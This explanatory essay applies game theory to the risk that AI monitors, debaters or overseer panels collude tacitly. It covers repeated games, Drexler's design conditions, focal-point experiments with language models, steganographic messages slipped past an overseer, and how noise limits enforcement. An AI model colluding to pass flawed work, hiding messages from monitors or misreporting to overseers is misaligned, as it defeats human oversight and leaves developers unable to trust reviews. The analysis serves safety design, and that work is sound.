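# When large action spaces and noise make coordination between AI agents harder

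## What is tacit coordination, and why might AI overseers collude?

Tacit coordination occurs when several agents match their actions without communicating or agreeing to. The best-known cases come from markets. *Regulating Collusion* (Chassang and Ortner, 2022) describes how the three largest American tobacco firms charged nearly the same prices between 1928 and 1940 and changed them in tandem, although there was no evidence of an express agreement. Coordination becomes collusion when it benefits the agents at the expense of someone they ought to compete with or serve.

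AI developers face a version of the same problem. AI systems produce more work than people can check, so many safety plans have some AI systems check, criticise or oversee others. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that these plans tend to rely on the systems having different objectives, and that collusion would undermine them immediately. The systems could collude without being programmed to. Researchers in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, have long examined when this kind of unspoken coordination survives. It tends to fail when the agents have many possible actions, when their interactions differ each time, when they see only noisy signs of what the others did, or when they know which round is the last.

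### Three forms of the worry

In one possible setup, one model writes software and a second model, the monitor, reviews each change before it goes live. The monitor colludes if it recognises a planted flaw and lets it through. It might do this because the two models swap roles from job to job, and it could benefit from the same leniency when its own code is reviewed. Or both models might have goals that they could pursue more easily under less human control.

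AI systems could also collude in a debate. In the setup that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue before a human judge, and each tries to win by exposing the other's errors. The debaters collude if each leaves the other's weak points alone. They have less reason to do this than the monitor has to be lenient, because under a strict win-or-lose score no arrangement can raise both scores at once. They would need a shared goal outside the score, such as keeping the judge ignorant of something.

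In the last setting, a panel of overseers watches one system, and any member can raise an alarm. The panel colludes if every member sees a problem and stays silent. One honest alarm is enough to break the collusion, and each member may gain by being the one who raises it.

An overseer can also fail without any bargain with the agent it oversees. Hammond and colleagues note that the overseer might score better by reporting what a person would expect to see than by reporting what that agent did.

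### What counts as collusion

Lawyers and game theorists define collusion differently. Chassang and Ortner explain that American courts ask how firms arrived at their conduct, and that in recent decades successful cases have almost always included evidence of overt communication. Game theorists look only at the conduct. By their definition, a firm competes if it sets the price that maximizes its current profit, given what its rivals do. Firms collude if they coordinate on an equilibrium (a set of plans that no firm can gain by abandoning alone) that keeps prices above the competitive level. Such an equilibrium depends on rewarding firms that keep their prices high and punishing firms that cut them.

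For AI overseers, the game-theoretic definition is more useful, because a flaw that gets past a monitor does the same damage whether or not the monitor and the author exchanged messages.

Collusion is usually called explicit if the parties communicate and tacit if they do not. Hammond and colleagues, who define AI collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems, expect this distinction to become less clear. Language models can hide messages inside innocent-looking text (steganography). In a 2024 experiment by Motwani and colleagues, GPT-4, a weak model by current standards, got covert messages past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time, and success rates rose when the communicating models shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked. Systems can also act alike without exchanging messages because of a common cause, such as similar training.

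Suspicious behaviour alone does not meet either definition of collusion. Firms sometimes set prices that make no competitive sense because they misjudge their rivals or make mistakes, and Chassang and Ortner warn against reading collusion into every such case. Similarly, a monitor that misses a flaw may just be bad at finding flaws.

### Selection and enforcement

Agents that would gain from colluding but cannot talk must solve two problems. The selection problem is arriving at the same joint plan when several are possible. The enforcement problem is keeping each agent to the plan when breaking it would benefit that agent in the short run.

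Some situations involve only equilibrium selection or only enforcement. Drivers who must all keep left or all keep right face only a selection problem, because nobody gains by switching once everyone keeps left. Two firms with a secret written price agreement have already chosen what to do, but they still face an enforcement problem because each could earn more this month by undercutting the other. Tacit collusion usually involves both problems, and its game-theoretic definition includes both coordinating on an equilibrium and the rewards and punishments that sustain it. Chassang and Ortner find it "in a sense surprising" that firms do not manage to collude tacitly. They attribute this mostly to the selection problem, because miscoordination is costly and communication has proved important for establishing cooperation in experiments.

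A measure that stops agents from enforcing a shared plan may not stop them from finding one, and vice versa. Agents that cannot see what their partners did cannot reliably punish deviations, but they may still have found the same plan. If there are millions of possible plans, agents may never find a common one, even though they would have kept to any plan they found.

Some bad outcomes need no enforcement. If a developer rewards each member of a panel for agreeing with the majority, each member does best by staying silent when all the others do. Chassang and Ortner describe a market analogue from the economist Peter Diamond, in which every shop may charge the monopoly price, even in a single round of competition, because shoppers bear a cost for each additional shop they visit. Measures that target enforcement don't help in such cases.

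### Permanent retaliation in the prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of the enforcement problem. Two agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell is agent 1's payoff and the second is agent 2's.

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent 1 defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

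In a simple example, two AI systems review each other's work for a developer who rewards them for reporting faults. A system cooperates with the other by passing its faulty work and defects by reporting it, so what counts as cooperation between the systems is collusion from the developer's point of view. If they interact only once, each does better by reporting, whatever the other does. Reporting earns it 5 instead of 3 if the other passes its work, and 1 instead of 0 if the other reports it. Both therefore report, each gets 1, and the developer gets honest reviews.

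Now let them play a repeated game, in which the same agents face the same situation over and over and can react to the past. Write δ for the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much an agent values the next round relative to the present one. Both agents follow a rule of permanent retaliation: cooperate until somebody defects, then defect forever. An agent that always cooperates receives

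3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ).

An agent that defects now takes 5 once and 1 in every later round:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ / (1 − δ).

Continuing to cooperate is worthwhile when the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5. A player who defects gains 2 once and loses 2 in each later round, and at δ = 0.5 the later losses are together worth exactly 2 today. Cooperating yields 30 against 14 for defecting at δ = 0.9, but only about 4.3 against 5.4 at δ = 0.3.

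*Folk theorem with perfect monitoring* (Heller, 2026) uses the same payoffs and gives the general formula for the threshold as the gain from defecting once (5 − 3) divided by the gap between the temptation and the punishment (5 − 1). Raising the reward for a lone report from 5 to 9 would lift the threshold to 0.75. A developer who raises the reward for reporting faults therefore makes silence harder to sustain, at least in this model.

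The discount factor can also represent the chance that the game continues. Rasmusen (2005) explains in the textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information* that a constant chance of the game ending after each round has much the same effect as impatience. Two reviewers that weigh present and future equally would need at least an even chance of meeting again after every round.

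A threat works only if the agent would carry it out. Permanent retaliation is credible because defecting forever is the best reply to a partner that will defect forever. Tit for tat, under which each agent copies the other's previous move, is gentler but often not credible. After a single defection, two tit-for-tat players alternate between payoffs of 5 and 0, averaging 2.5 per round. The injured player would do better to overlook the defection and return to 3 per round, as Rasmusen points out for the game without discounting, so its threat to retaliate is empty.

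### The folk theorem

The prisoner's dilemma is one instance of a much more general result, the folk theorem, so named because game theorists knew the basic idea in the 1950s before anyone had formally published it. If agents care enough about the future, see what the others do, and never reach a round they know to be the last, then almost any pattern of behaviour can sustain itself, provided that each agent gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. In the example above, that minimum is 1.

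Each of these assumptions matters. Agents who are too impatient take the quick gain. If agents know which round is last, they can't be punished later for what they do in it, and backward induction (reasoning from the last round to the first) then removes the threat of punishment from every earlier round. Rasmusen stresses that a small, constant chance of the game ending does not have this effect. Heller treats perfect monitoring, where every agent sees every move, as essential to permanent retaliation and as the most favourable case for cooperation. Under imperfect monitoring, agents see only noisy signals, and an unlucky signal can trigger undeserved punishment.

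For three or more agents, Rasmusen adds the condition that the others must be able to punish a deviator without punishing themselves. Overseers that all receive one common score cannot do this, though they also have little reason to deviate.

The theorem establishes that collusion can be an equilibrium, but it gives no reason to expect that equilibrium over another. Permanent defection is also an equilibrium, and so is nearly every pattern in between. Two patient agents could cooperate in every round and earn 3 each. They could also settle on a pattern in which one defects every fourth round while the other keeps cooperating, so that the first averages 3.5 and the second 2.25. Both agents prefer this to mutual defection, but each would rather be the one who averages 3.5. Even in a five-round prisoner's dilemma, each player has more than two billion possible strategies, according to a count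 Rasmusen cites.

So repetition helps agents enforce an equilibrium but, if anything, makes it harder for them to select one. Two AI reviewers with no shared goals and no communication channel could in principle maintain mutual leniency through the prospect of retaliation alone, so the worry about collusion is coherent. But the folk theorem doesn't explain how they would reach that arrangement in the first place.

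### Drexler's conditions

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, turned these ideas into advice for designers. He considers how to get trustworthy answers from question-answering systems that may be far more capable than people and that nobody can trust individually. Drexler argues that whether such systems would collude when checking one another depends on circumstances that designers choose. This is his reply to the familiar objection that any such checking would fail because the systems would collude.

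Drexler's report lists five conditions that help collusion and five opposites that disrupt it. His later restatement, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), adds communication as the fourth, making six of each. Most of these conditions work mainly through either selection or enforcement, though Drexler does not sort them that way.

| | Helps collusion (A) | Disrupts collusion (B) | Works mainly through |
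|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Few actors | Many actors | Both |
| 2 | The plan survives some defectors | The plan fails unless everyone joins | Enforcement |
| 3 | Similar actors, e.g. with shared histories and aims | Diverse actors, e.g. with opposed aims | Selection |
| 4 | Any two actors can communicate freely | Information flows only through limited channels | Selection |
| 5 | Repeated decisions, visible actions | One-off decisions, little visibility | Enforcement |
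| 6 | Common knowledge of conditions 1 to 5 | No shared knowledge of strategically relevant facts | Selection |

Common knowledge, in the sixth row, requires more than everyone knowing a fact. Each actor must also know that the others know it, that the others know the actor knows it, and so on.

Drexler also claims that the conditions that disrupt collusion take little extra effort to create, because they are good engineering practice anyway. A designer who wants good answers will have several different systems propose them and several different critics look for flaws, and any one critic could expose a deception. Critics and proposers naturally have opposed objectives. A designer who wants stable results will use a fixed model that carries no memory from one problem to the next, so it in effect makes a series of one-off decisions. The 2025 restatement includes these practices in a larger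 arrangement that resembles a human organisation: AI systems compete to draft plans, people choose among the plans with help from competing AI advisers, specialised agents carry them out, and other systems monitor progress and report to people.

The list is sensible, but the argument behind it is informal. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* describes the perspective as "inspired by elementary game theory", and neither version contains a formal model or any data. The list gives the direction of each condition's effect but not its size. A designer learns that more actors tend to make collusion harder, but not whether five are enough, or whether strongly meeting one disrupting condition makes up for the absence of another.

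The conditions also interact. Adding overseers (B1) makes collusion less likely only if the plan is sensitive to defectors (B2) and the overseers have some real diversity (B3). Suppose each overseer has an independent 90% chance of going along with a plan to stay silent. If a single alarm stops the plan, ten overseers all stay silent about 35% of the time and twenty about 12%. If it takes a majority to stop the plan, ten overseers almost never stop it. If the overseers are copies that always choose alike, the chance that they all stay silent is 90% however many there are.

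The assumption about memory now holds less well than the others. A system that answers isolated questions may well face one-off decisions. But agents that work together on a project for days, keep notes and read one another's output are much closer to the repeated game with visible actions that Drexler lists as making collusion easier.

Critics reject the conclusion outright. The essay *A common sense case for mutually misaligned AGIs allying* argues that powerful systems would ally against people even if they were hostile to one another, because they could negotiate with each other far faster than with people. There was still little evidence that might settle the matter in early 2025, when Hammond and colleagues found very few studies of how well oversight schemes withstand collusion. Researchers have begun to run experiments on AI agents that check each other's work.

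Four of Drexler's conditions can be examined more closely because theorists have modeled them and experimenters can vary them. They are whether agents can observe one another, whether they meet again, what knowledge they share, and how many of them there are. Observability and repetition mainly affect enforcement. The threshold of 0.5 in the example assumes that each agent sees every move without error and knows of no last round, and we can work out what happens to the threshold when either assumption fails. Shared knowledge matters more for selection, since agents that cannot talk can only use their common background to predict which plan the others will pick. Extra actors complicate both enforcement and selection. Similarity needs separate treatment because agents that already want the same thing may have nothing to enforce.

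Drexler's list leaves out the size of the action space, which should matter a great deal for selection. The action space is the set of moves available to an agent at one decision. A player in the prisoner's dilemma has two moves, while an AI reviewer that writes its verdict in free text has too many to count. Even if two such reviewers are both willing to collude, they still have to choose the same way of doing it.

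## Do more options make it harder to settle on the same plan?

Two agents that each pick at random from m equally good options match with probability 1/m, because the second has one chance in m of picking the same option as the first. They match 1% of the time with 100 options and 0.01% of the time with 10,000. A match is much rarer with more agents, since all n agents pick the same option with probability 1/mⁿ⁻¹. Five agents with 100 options would all match about once in 100 million attempts.

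By this arithmetic, a large action space should protect very well against tacit collusion. Two AI reviewers trying to let flaws through only in certain files, without communicating about which ones, would almost never pick the same files by luck.

But agents rarely pick every option with equal probability. Suppose each agent picks one standout option 40% of the time and spreads its other choices evenly over the rest. Two agents both pick the standout option 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time, whether there are 100 options or 10,000. (Lucky matches on the other options add less than half a percentage point.) The difficulty of the selection problem therefore depends much more on how concentrated the agents' choices are on the same few options than on how many options there are. The number of agents also matters, since five agents would all pick the standout option only about 1% of the time.

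An agent that wants to match can do better than this by always picking the standout option, so that success depends only on what the others choose. Suppose that, compared with not trying, the agent gains G if everyone picks the same option and loses L otherwise. With one partner who picks the standout option 40% of the time, trying is worthwhile if G is more than 1.5 times L. With four such partners, who must all pick that option, the plan succeeds 2.6% of the time and G has to be about 38 times L.

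It is also easy to overcount the options, because m should count only options that lead to different results. A reviewer that writes in free text can phrase an approval in many ways, but all of them let the code through. Approving or staying silent is also an obvious choice for a monitor that is cooperating with the agent it monitors.

### Focal points

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people who can't communicate often solve coordination problems by looking for a focal point, an option that stands out to all of them. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people who each name a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize if they match. Only 100 of the 10,000 possible pairs win, but people often converge on 1, 50 or 100. Standard game theory doesn't explain this, because all 100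 matching pairs are equilibria with the same payoff. An option tends to stand out if it is the only one with or without some property, the middle of a range, or an extreme.

Economists are less sure how people find focal points. People might ask what they should do as a team, or each might play the best reply to a partner they assume picks at random. Bardsley and Ule (2017), in *Focal points revisited*, designed games in which these two accounts lead to different choices, and the results did not fit the best-reply account.

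Focal points have worked best in experiments where the players rank the outcomes the same way, as Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) point out. Colluding agents may rank them differently. Two agents can both prefer some joint plan to none but disagree about which one, as with the repeated-game pattern that gives one agent 3.5 a round and the other 2.25.

Researchers measure matching with the coordination index. If n agents choose among m options, and nⱼ of them choose option j, the index is

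CI = Σ nⱼ(nⱼ − 1) / (n(n − 1)),

where the sum runs over all m options. This is the probability that two agents drawn at random from the group chose the same option. The normalised coordination index multiplies it by the number of options:

NCI = m × CI.

Agents that choose at random score about 1 on the normalised index (NCI), and agents that all agree score m, the number of options. If ten agents split 6, 2, 1, 1 and 0 over five options, CI = (30 + 2)/90 ≈ 0.36 and NCI ≈ 1.8.

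The normalised index measures improvement over chance, so a high value doesn't imply that agents match reliably. Two agents that favour the same one of 10,000 options, and each pick it 40% of the time, would score about 1,600 but still fail to match 84% of the time.

### How well language models match

Aharon and colleagues gave more than 20 language models two sets of 14 multiple-choice questions that other researchers had put to around 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. One Nottingham question offers Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. Each question came with one of three instructions: pick an option, guess what a partner picks, or coordinate with a partner. The models answered each question 90 times, 30 in each of three random orderings of the options.

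The table gives the normalised index, averaged over questions, for people and for the largest Llama and Qwen models in the study, which are Meta's 70-billion-parameter model and Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter model.

| Question set | Instruction | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | Pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam | Guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam | Coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
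| Nottingham | Pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham | Guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham | Coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

Models from the same family match each other about as often as people do, or more often. On a question with five options, a score of 2.50 means that two answers match half the time, and the human score of 2.18 means they match 44% of the time. But all the agents on a panel need to match, which is less likely than a match between two. For example, two agents match 44% of the time if 64% of agents choose one option and the rest split evenly over the other four. Five agents choosing independently would then all match only about 11% of the time.

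Mixing families lowers the scores. When Aharon and colleagues pooled models from different families, the models kept up with people on the Amsterdam questions but fell clearly behind on the Nottingham ones under "guess" and "coordinate". (The paper's text also puts people ahead of each single family on those Nottingham tasks, which is hard to square with most of the averages above.)

In the "pick" rows, where people simply pick, they match at close to the chance rate. They improve a lot when they try to coordinate. Llama and Qwen improve much less because they already match without being asked to. On one question about prizes, the models scored slightly higher under "pick" than under "coordinate" (2.80 against 2.71). Much of their matching therefore seems to come from similar habits rather than from working out what a partner will do. That similarity would be even stronger among copies of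 one model.

This would also explain why more reasoning didn't help. Aharon and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning for GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, two open-weight models from OpenAI, and found no reliable gain and sometimes a loss. The larger model often produced an elaborate rationale and then chose the first option on the list, which doesn't help agents coordinate when the order changes between runs. But position is a good focal point for two agents that see the same list in the same order, so the experiment may understate how well AI reviewers would coordinate on identical input. A developer could remove this cue by shuffling the list separately for each reviewer.

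The models did badly where the human focal point depended on culture or on common sense about numbers. Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people guessing a partner's choice mostly named 2000, while many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime. People coordinating on a prize overwhelmingly chose money, but the models most often chose chocolate. On the question about times of the week, people overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers.

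Small changes to the prompt fixed some of these failures. When the prompt placed both partners in Nottingham, the models chose Saturday night nearly every time and scored 4.74 out of 5 under "coordinate". The same change did not help with a choice between Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, where people favoured Florida and the models tended to choose the first option listed. When told to choose the most distinctive option, almost all of the models chose Ontario, the only Canadian place on the list, and they scored about as well as people (2.86 against 2.88).

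An unusual sense of what stands out doesn't prevent AI systems from colluding, as long as they share it. The effect of the prompts is more worrying, because a single line of common instructions can give models a focal point they didn't have before, and reviewers that work for the same developer may well share such instructions.

A plan with many parts has far more possible versions than a multiple-choice question has answers. Aharon and colleagues tested coordination on plans with several parts using the Bargaining Table, a game in which two players each assign every disk on a board to one player or the other. If they agree about a disk, the player who gets it earns its value, and if they disagree, both lose 20% of that value. With five disks, each player has 32 possible assignments, so two players choosing at random would have a 1 in 32 chance of agreeing on all five. When GPT-oss-120B was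 paired with the recorded choices of university students, the two sides earned a combined total of about 61 points over ten boards, compared with 51 when students played students. The model played much like a simple program that gives each disk to the nearest player.

A rule like "nearest player" assigns every disk at once, and would work as well for 50 disks as for five. It worked here even though each player wanted more disks, so Isoni and colleagues' caveat about conflicting interests isn't decisive. If an obvious rule picks one plan out of a huge action space, the size of the space does little to prevent coordination.

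The detailed scores come mostly from open-weight models released in 2024 and 2025, and are probably out of date for the strongest current systems. Larger models did better at the Bargaining Table, so the failures may not last.

### Finding a convention without shared labels

Focal points require agents to see the options in roughly the same way. In *Learning How to Cooperate*, Crawford and Haller (1990) consider players who have no shared names for their options but play the same game repeatedly and see the outcome of each round. A rule like "take the first one" doesn't help them, but once they happen to match, they can use that precedent as a focal point and repeat the actions that worked.

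*Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?* (Goyal and Janssen, 1996) compares games with two and three options. With two options, each player picks at random every round until they match, then sticks to its choice. On average, they have one failed round before matching. With three options, they match in the first round a third of the time. If they don't, both switch to the option neither picked, so they match in the second round. The average is then two-thirds of a failed round, which makes coordinating easier with three options than with two.

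A similar trick works for any number of options, m. With a million options, the players almost certainly fail to match in the first round, but they can then limit themselves to the two options they chose. If each player tosses a coin in every later round to decide between its own first choice and its partner's, they match half the time. The average number of failures before they match is 2(1 − 1/m), which is below two for any m.

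Repetition can therefore remove nearly all the protection that a large action space gives against coordination, as long as the players see each other's choices and face the same options again. A reviewer that never learns what its partner did cannot use repetition to coordinate.

Goyal and Janssen doubt that rational players can get even this far starting from nothing. After two players match on one of two options, they could do equally well by both repeating that choice or by both alternating from then on, but if one repeats and the other alternates, their next choices will differ. Any finite history fits infinitely many such patterns, so Goyal and Janssen conclude that agents need an existing convention to build a new one. This seems logically right, but the convention required is very modest, and language models trained on human text probably share it.

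The number of players also matters. Crawford's *Adaptive Dynamics in Coordination Games* (1995) seeks to explain experiments in which the equilibrium people learned to play varied systematically with the payoff rule and the size of the group. In his model, this variation arises from how widely players' beliefs differ while they are still learning.

### The electronic mail game

A rich output space also leaves room for hidden signals, so agents might tell each other the plan instead of guessing it. But this may not be enough if each agent has to be sure that the message arrived, that the other is sure of this too, and so on. Ariel Rubinstein's electronic mail game (1989) is the classic demonstration.

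Two players each choose A or B. The world is in one of two states, a or b, and a is more likely. Both players gain M if they both choose A in state a or both choose B in state b. A player who chooses B while the other chooses A loses L in either state, and L is larger than M, so B is the risky action.

Only player 1 learns the state. If it is b, player 1's computer automatically sends a message to player 2's computer, which automatically sends a confirmation, which player 1's computer confirms in turn, and so on. Each message gets lost with a small probability ε, and the exchange then stops. The players see only how many messages their own computers sent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* gives state a a probability of 0.51 and state b 0.49. With those numbers and ε = 1%, the reasoning goes like this:

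1. Player 1 learns that the state is a. Choosing B could cost it L and could not gain it anything, so it chooses A.
2. Player 2 receives no message. Either the state is a (probability 0.51), or it is b and the first message got lost (0.49 × 0.01). State a is about 99% likely, and in that state player 1 chooses A. Player 2 therefore chooses A.
3. Player 1 knows that the state is b and has sent a message, but receives no confirmation. Either its message got lost (probability ε) or the confirmation did (probability (1 − ε)ε). The chance that its own message got lost is 1/(2 − ε), or slightly more than half. Player 2 would then have received nothing and would choose A. So B loses L more than half the time and gains M less than half the time at best. Since L is larger than M, player 1 chooses A.
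4. Player 2 receives the first message and confirms it, but hears nothing more. Its confirmation is slightly more likely to have got lost than player 1's reply to it. If the confirmation got lost, player 1 is in the position described in step 3 and chooses A. Player 2 therefore chooses A as well.

The same argument applies after any number of messages. At ε = 1%, the computers send 100 messages on average before one gets lost, yet the players never choose B. If the state were common knowledge, both choosing B would be an equilibrium. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) calls this a sharp discontinuity, because no finite number of levels of knowing that the other knows brings the players any closer to that equilibrium. According to *Faulty Communication*, the result also holds when the timing of messages is more realistic, and when there are more than two players who meet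 publicly but never all at once.

A slightly unreliable channel does not necessarily make collusion impossible, because step 3 relies on L being larger than M. If M(1 − ε) is larger than L, player 1 can reasonably choose B without a confirmation, and the chain of reasoning never starts. The argument still holds if a developer imposes a heavy penalty on an agent caught colluding alone.

The automatic confirmations also make coordination harder. If player 1's computer sends one message and both players know that no reply will follow, player 1 can be 99% sure that player 2 received it. With M = 1 and L = 2, choosing B then gives player 1 an expected payoff of 0.99 − 0.02 = 0.97, while choosing A in state b gives 0. Both choosing B after a message is therefore an equilibrium, and in state b they both choose B 99% of the time. With automatic confirmations, they can't coordinate on B even after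 100 confirmed messages.

Some uncertainty about timing is also harmless. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) gives an example in which two players want to launch a joint attack. The second player starts at one of two random moments, and how long messages take depends on which moment it was. In the best equilibrium, the players still attack successfully whenever the prospects are good.

Real agents may also stop reasoning long before step 100. *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (2020) cites mixed evidence on whether thinking through more levels of "I know that you know" helps people coordinate, with some studies favouring fewer levels. An agent that stops after three levels and treats the plan as settled will go ahead where a perfect reasoner would hold back, so doubt alone may not keep AI systems from colluding.

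### Why private noise favours caution

In 1993 Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme developed a related idea, now called global games, in which agents see the payoffs themselves with a small private error. In a stag hunt, for example, two hunters each choose between hunting a stag, which takes both of them, and catching a hare alone. Each gets 4 if both hunt the stag. A hunter who tries for the stag alone gets 0, and one who catches a hare gets s whatever the other does.

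If both hunters know s exactly and it lies between 0 and 4, it is an equilibrium for both to hunt the stag and also for both to catch hares. Suppose instead that each hunter sees s with a tiny error of its own and hunts the stag only when its estimate is below some cutoff. A hunter whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff doesn't know whether the other's is slightly higher or lower, so it gives the other an even chance of joining. The stag is then worth 2 on average, so the cutoff must be 2.

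Both hunters therefore choose the hare if it is worth 3, although each would get 4 from the stag, but they hunt the stag if the hare is worth only 1. Private noise favours the safe action only when a hunter would lose more from a failed attempt at cooperation than they would gain from a successful one.

Two potential colluders with a gain of G and a loss of L therefore collude only if G is larger than L. The condition gets stricter when all n agents have to join. An agent at the cutoff considers every number of joining partners, from none to n − 1, equally likely, so it puts the chance that everyone joins at 1/n. G then has to exceed (n − 1) times L. Five overseers would need a gain more than four times the loss, even if the noise were very small.

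The noise has to be private. If the agents all read the same slightly wrong figure, each knows what the others saw, and both equilibria are possible again.

### A stag hunt with corrupted reports

In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) had language models play stag hunts in groups of two to five, for up to four rounds. They used seven models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and all the agents in a group ran on the same model. An agent that chose stag received 4 if enough agents chose it and 0 otherwise, while an agent that chose hare always received 2. The agents announced their choices one after another in a public transcript.

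Some agents in each group were "corrupted". After a corrupted agent chose, the software reversed its choice in both the transcript and the actual result, and had the same model write a justification for the reversed choice. The other agents did not know which reports were false, or how many.

In groups of five that needed at least three stag hunters, the agents' original choices would have met the target in 97% of rounds with one corrupted agent and in 78% with four. Actual success fell from 97% to 12% over the same range. Arithmetic explains most of that drop, because with three or more corrupted agents, the hunt fails even if all five choose the stag.

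The agents took earlier reports into account. Honest agents were about 50 percentage points more likely to choose the stag when all earlier reports were stag reports than when none were. Simple cutoff rules, under which an agent hunts the stag if enough others seem to be joining, matched 83% to 85% of honest agents' choices for every model except Llama-3.1-8b, the smallest, for which they matched about 62%.

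So false reports discouraged the models only mildly, which is some evidence against the hope that noise will drive AI agents back to the safe action. But the prompt also pushed the agents away from the safe action, since it gave them the goal of helping the group reach the best equilibrium. The experiment also had no matched condition without corruption for the groups of five. And it did not test the mechanism behind the electronic mail game or global games, because all the agents read the same transcript and could see what the earlier speakers had seen. We still don't know whether language models would retreat to the safe action if each received its own noisy signal.

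## How much noise does it take to stop agents from enforcing a joint plan?

Two agents in the prisoner's dilemma above can keep cooperating at any discount factor of 0.5 or more if each sees exactly what the other did. If they see only noisy signals, they will sometimes punish a partner that did nothing wrong. These mistaken punishments reduce the gains from cooperating, and eliminate them if the signals are poor enough.

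Suppose both agents see the same signal, which turns bad 5% of the time when both cooperate and 50% of the time when one defects. They plan to cooperate until the signal turns bad, defect for a fixed number of rounds, then cooperate again. At δ = 0.9, three rounds of punishment are slightly too few, because an agent that breaks the plan gains 2 now and loses an expected 1.96 later. With four rounds, the expected loss rises to 2.41, so the plan holds. But the signal turns bad about once in every 20 rounds of cooperation even when neither agent has broken the plan, and the agents must then carry out the punishment anyway. This lowers the plan's value from 3 per round to about 2.73.

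### Price wars that nobody caused

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, worked out this logic for a cartel. The firms choose how much to produce and see only the market price, which depends on demand as well as their output. They restrict output until the price falls below a trigger price. Then they start a price war, in which they produce as much as they would without a cartel. After a fixed time, they restrict output again. A firm that overproduces earns more now but makes a price war more likely.

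In equilibrium no firm overproduces, so every price war starts because demand happened to be weak. All the firms know this, but they still fight the war, because if low prices didn't trigger price wars, no firm would have a reason to hold back its output.

In Green and Porter's model, sudden price wars hold a cartel together. Economists had usually read them as a sign that a cartel was falling apart or fighting off a new competitor. In the model's numerical example, the price has a 2.5% chance of falling below the trigger in any normal week and each war lasts ten weeks, so a war starts about once a year. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for American rail freight in the 1880s.

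Two AI reviewers that go easy on each other could likewise have periods when they report each other's faults, so a developer who sees them doing this can't rule out collusion.

The model covers how firms enforce a plan but not how they choose one. Green and Porter accept that firms could in principle settle on a trigger price and punishment length without talking, but they find it more natural to assume an explicit agreement because the plan is so complex.

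### When punishment costs more than cooperation earns

The cost of mistaken punishment is easy to calculate. Write p for the probability of a bad signal when both agents cooperate and q for its probability when one defects. Defecting gains 2 and raises the chance of punishment by q − p, so the punishment has to cost each agent at least 2/(q − p). Agents that cooperate bear that cost with probability p in every round. Their expected loss per round is therefore at least

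2p / (q − p).

With p = 0.05 and q = 0.50, the loss per round is 0.22, which leaves at most 2.78 out of 3. With p = 0.10 and q = 0.20, the loss is 2, which equals what the agents gain by cooperating instead of defecting, so a plan of this kind is worthless. With p = 0.45 and q = 0.50, the loss would be 18. More patience doesn't reduce the loss, because δ does not appear in the formula.

So a signal can be informative (a defection doubles the chance of a bad signal in the second case) and still be too weak to support this sort of plan. But punishing both agents after each bad signal is crude. They might instead punish only the one more likely to have defected, judge each other on a long record, or react to signals that only one of them can see.

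### A limit for every kind of plan

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, proved a limit that holds for all such plans:

gain from deviating ≤ √( δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance ).

- The gain from deviating is what an agent would earn on top of its planned payoff, per round, by following some other rule such as "always defect". It is an average over the whole game that gives later rounds less weight, in line with δ.
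- The factor δ/(1 − δ) is the weight of all future rounds together relative to the present one. It is 9 at δ = 0.9 and 99 at δ = 0.99.
- Detectability measures how much the deviation changes the probabilities of the signals. For each possible signal, take the difference between its probability under the plan and under the deviation, square it, and divide by its probability under the plan. Then add up the results.
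- The payoff variance measures how much the agent's own payoff varies from round to round when everyone follows the plan.

The variance belongs in the formula because agents can deter a deviation only by making later payoffs depend on signals. If an agent's later payoffs were the same whatever the signals were, it would have nothing to lose by defecting. The proof shows that deterring a given gain requires future payoffs to vary by a minimum amount, which is larger when the signals are less informative. Because agents discount the future, this variation also has to come fairly soon.

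For a bad signal that has probability 0.10 under cooperation and 0.20 under defection, detectability is

(0.10 − 0.20)²/0.10 + (0.90 − 0.80)²/0.90 ≈ 0.111.

If the probabilities are 0.45 and 0.50, it is

(0.45 − 0.50)²/0.45 + (0.55 − 0.50)²/0.55 ≈ 0.0101.

The noisier signal halves the gap between the two probabilities but reduces detectability by a factor of eleven. With the clearer signal and δ = 0.9, an agent's gain from deviating can be at most 1.0 times the standard deviation of its payoff. With the noisier signal, the limit is 0.3 times.

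Because of the square root, the largest gain the agents can deter grows more slowly than the importance of the future. Raising δ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the future eleven times as important but raises that gain only by a factor of 3.3. Patient agents can judge each other on a longer record and attach bigger consequences to the judgment, but a single bad signal is less likely to change a judgment based on a hundred rounds than one based on ten.

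### What the limit rules out in the prisoner's dilemma

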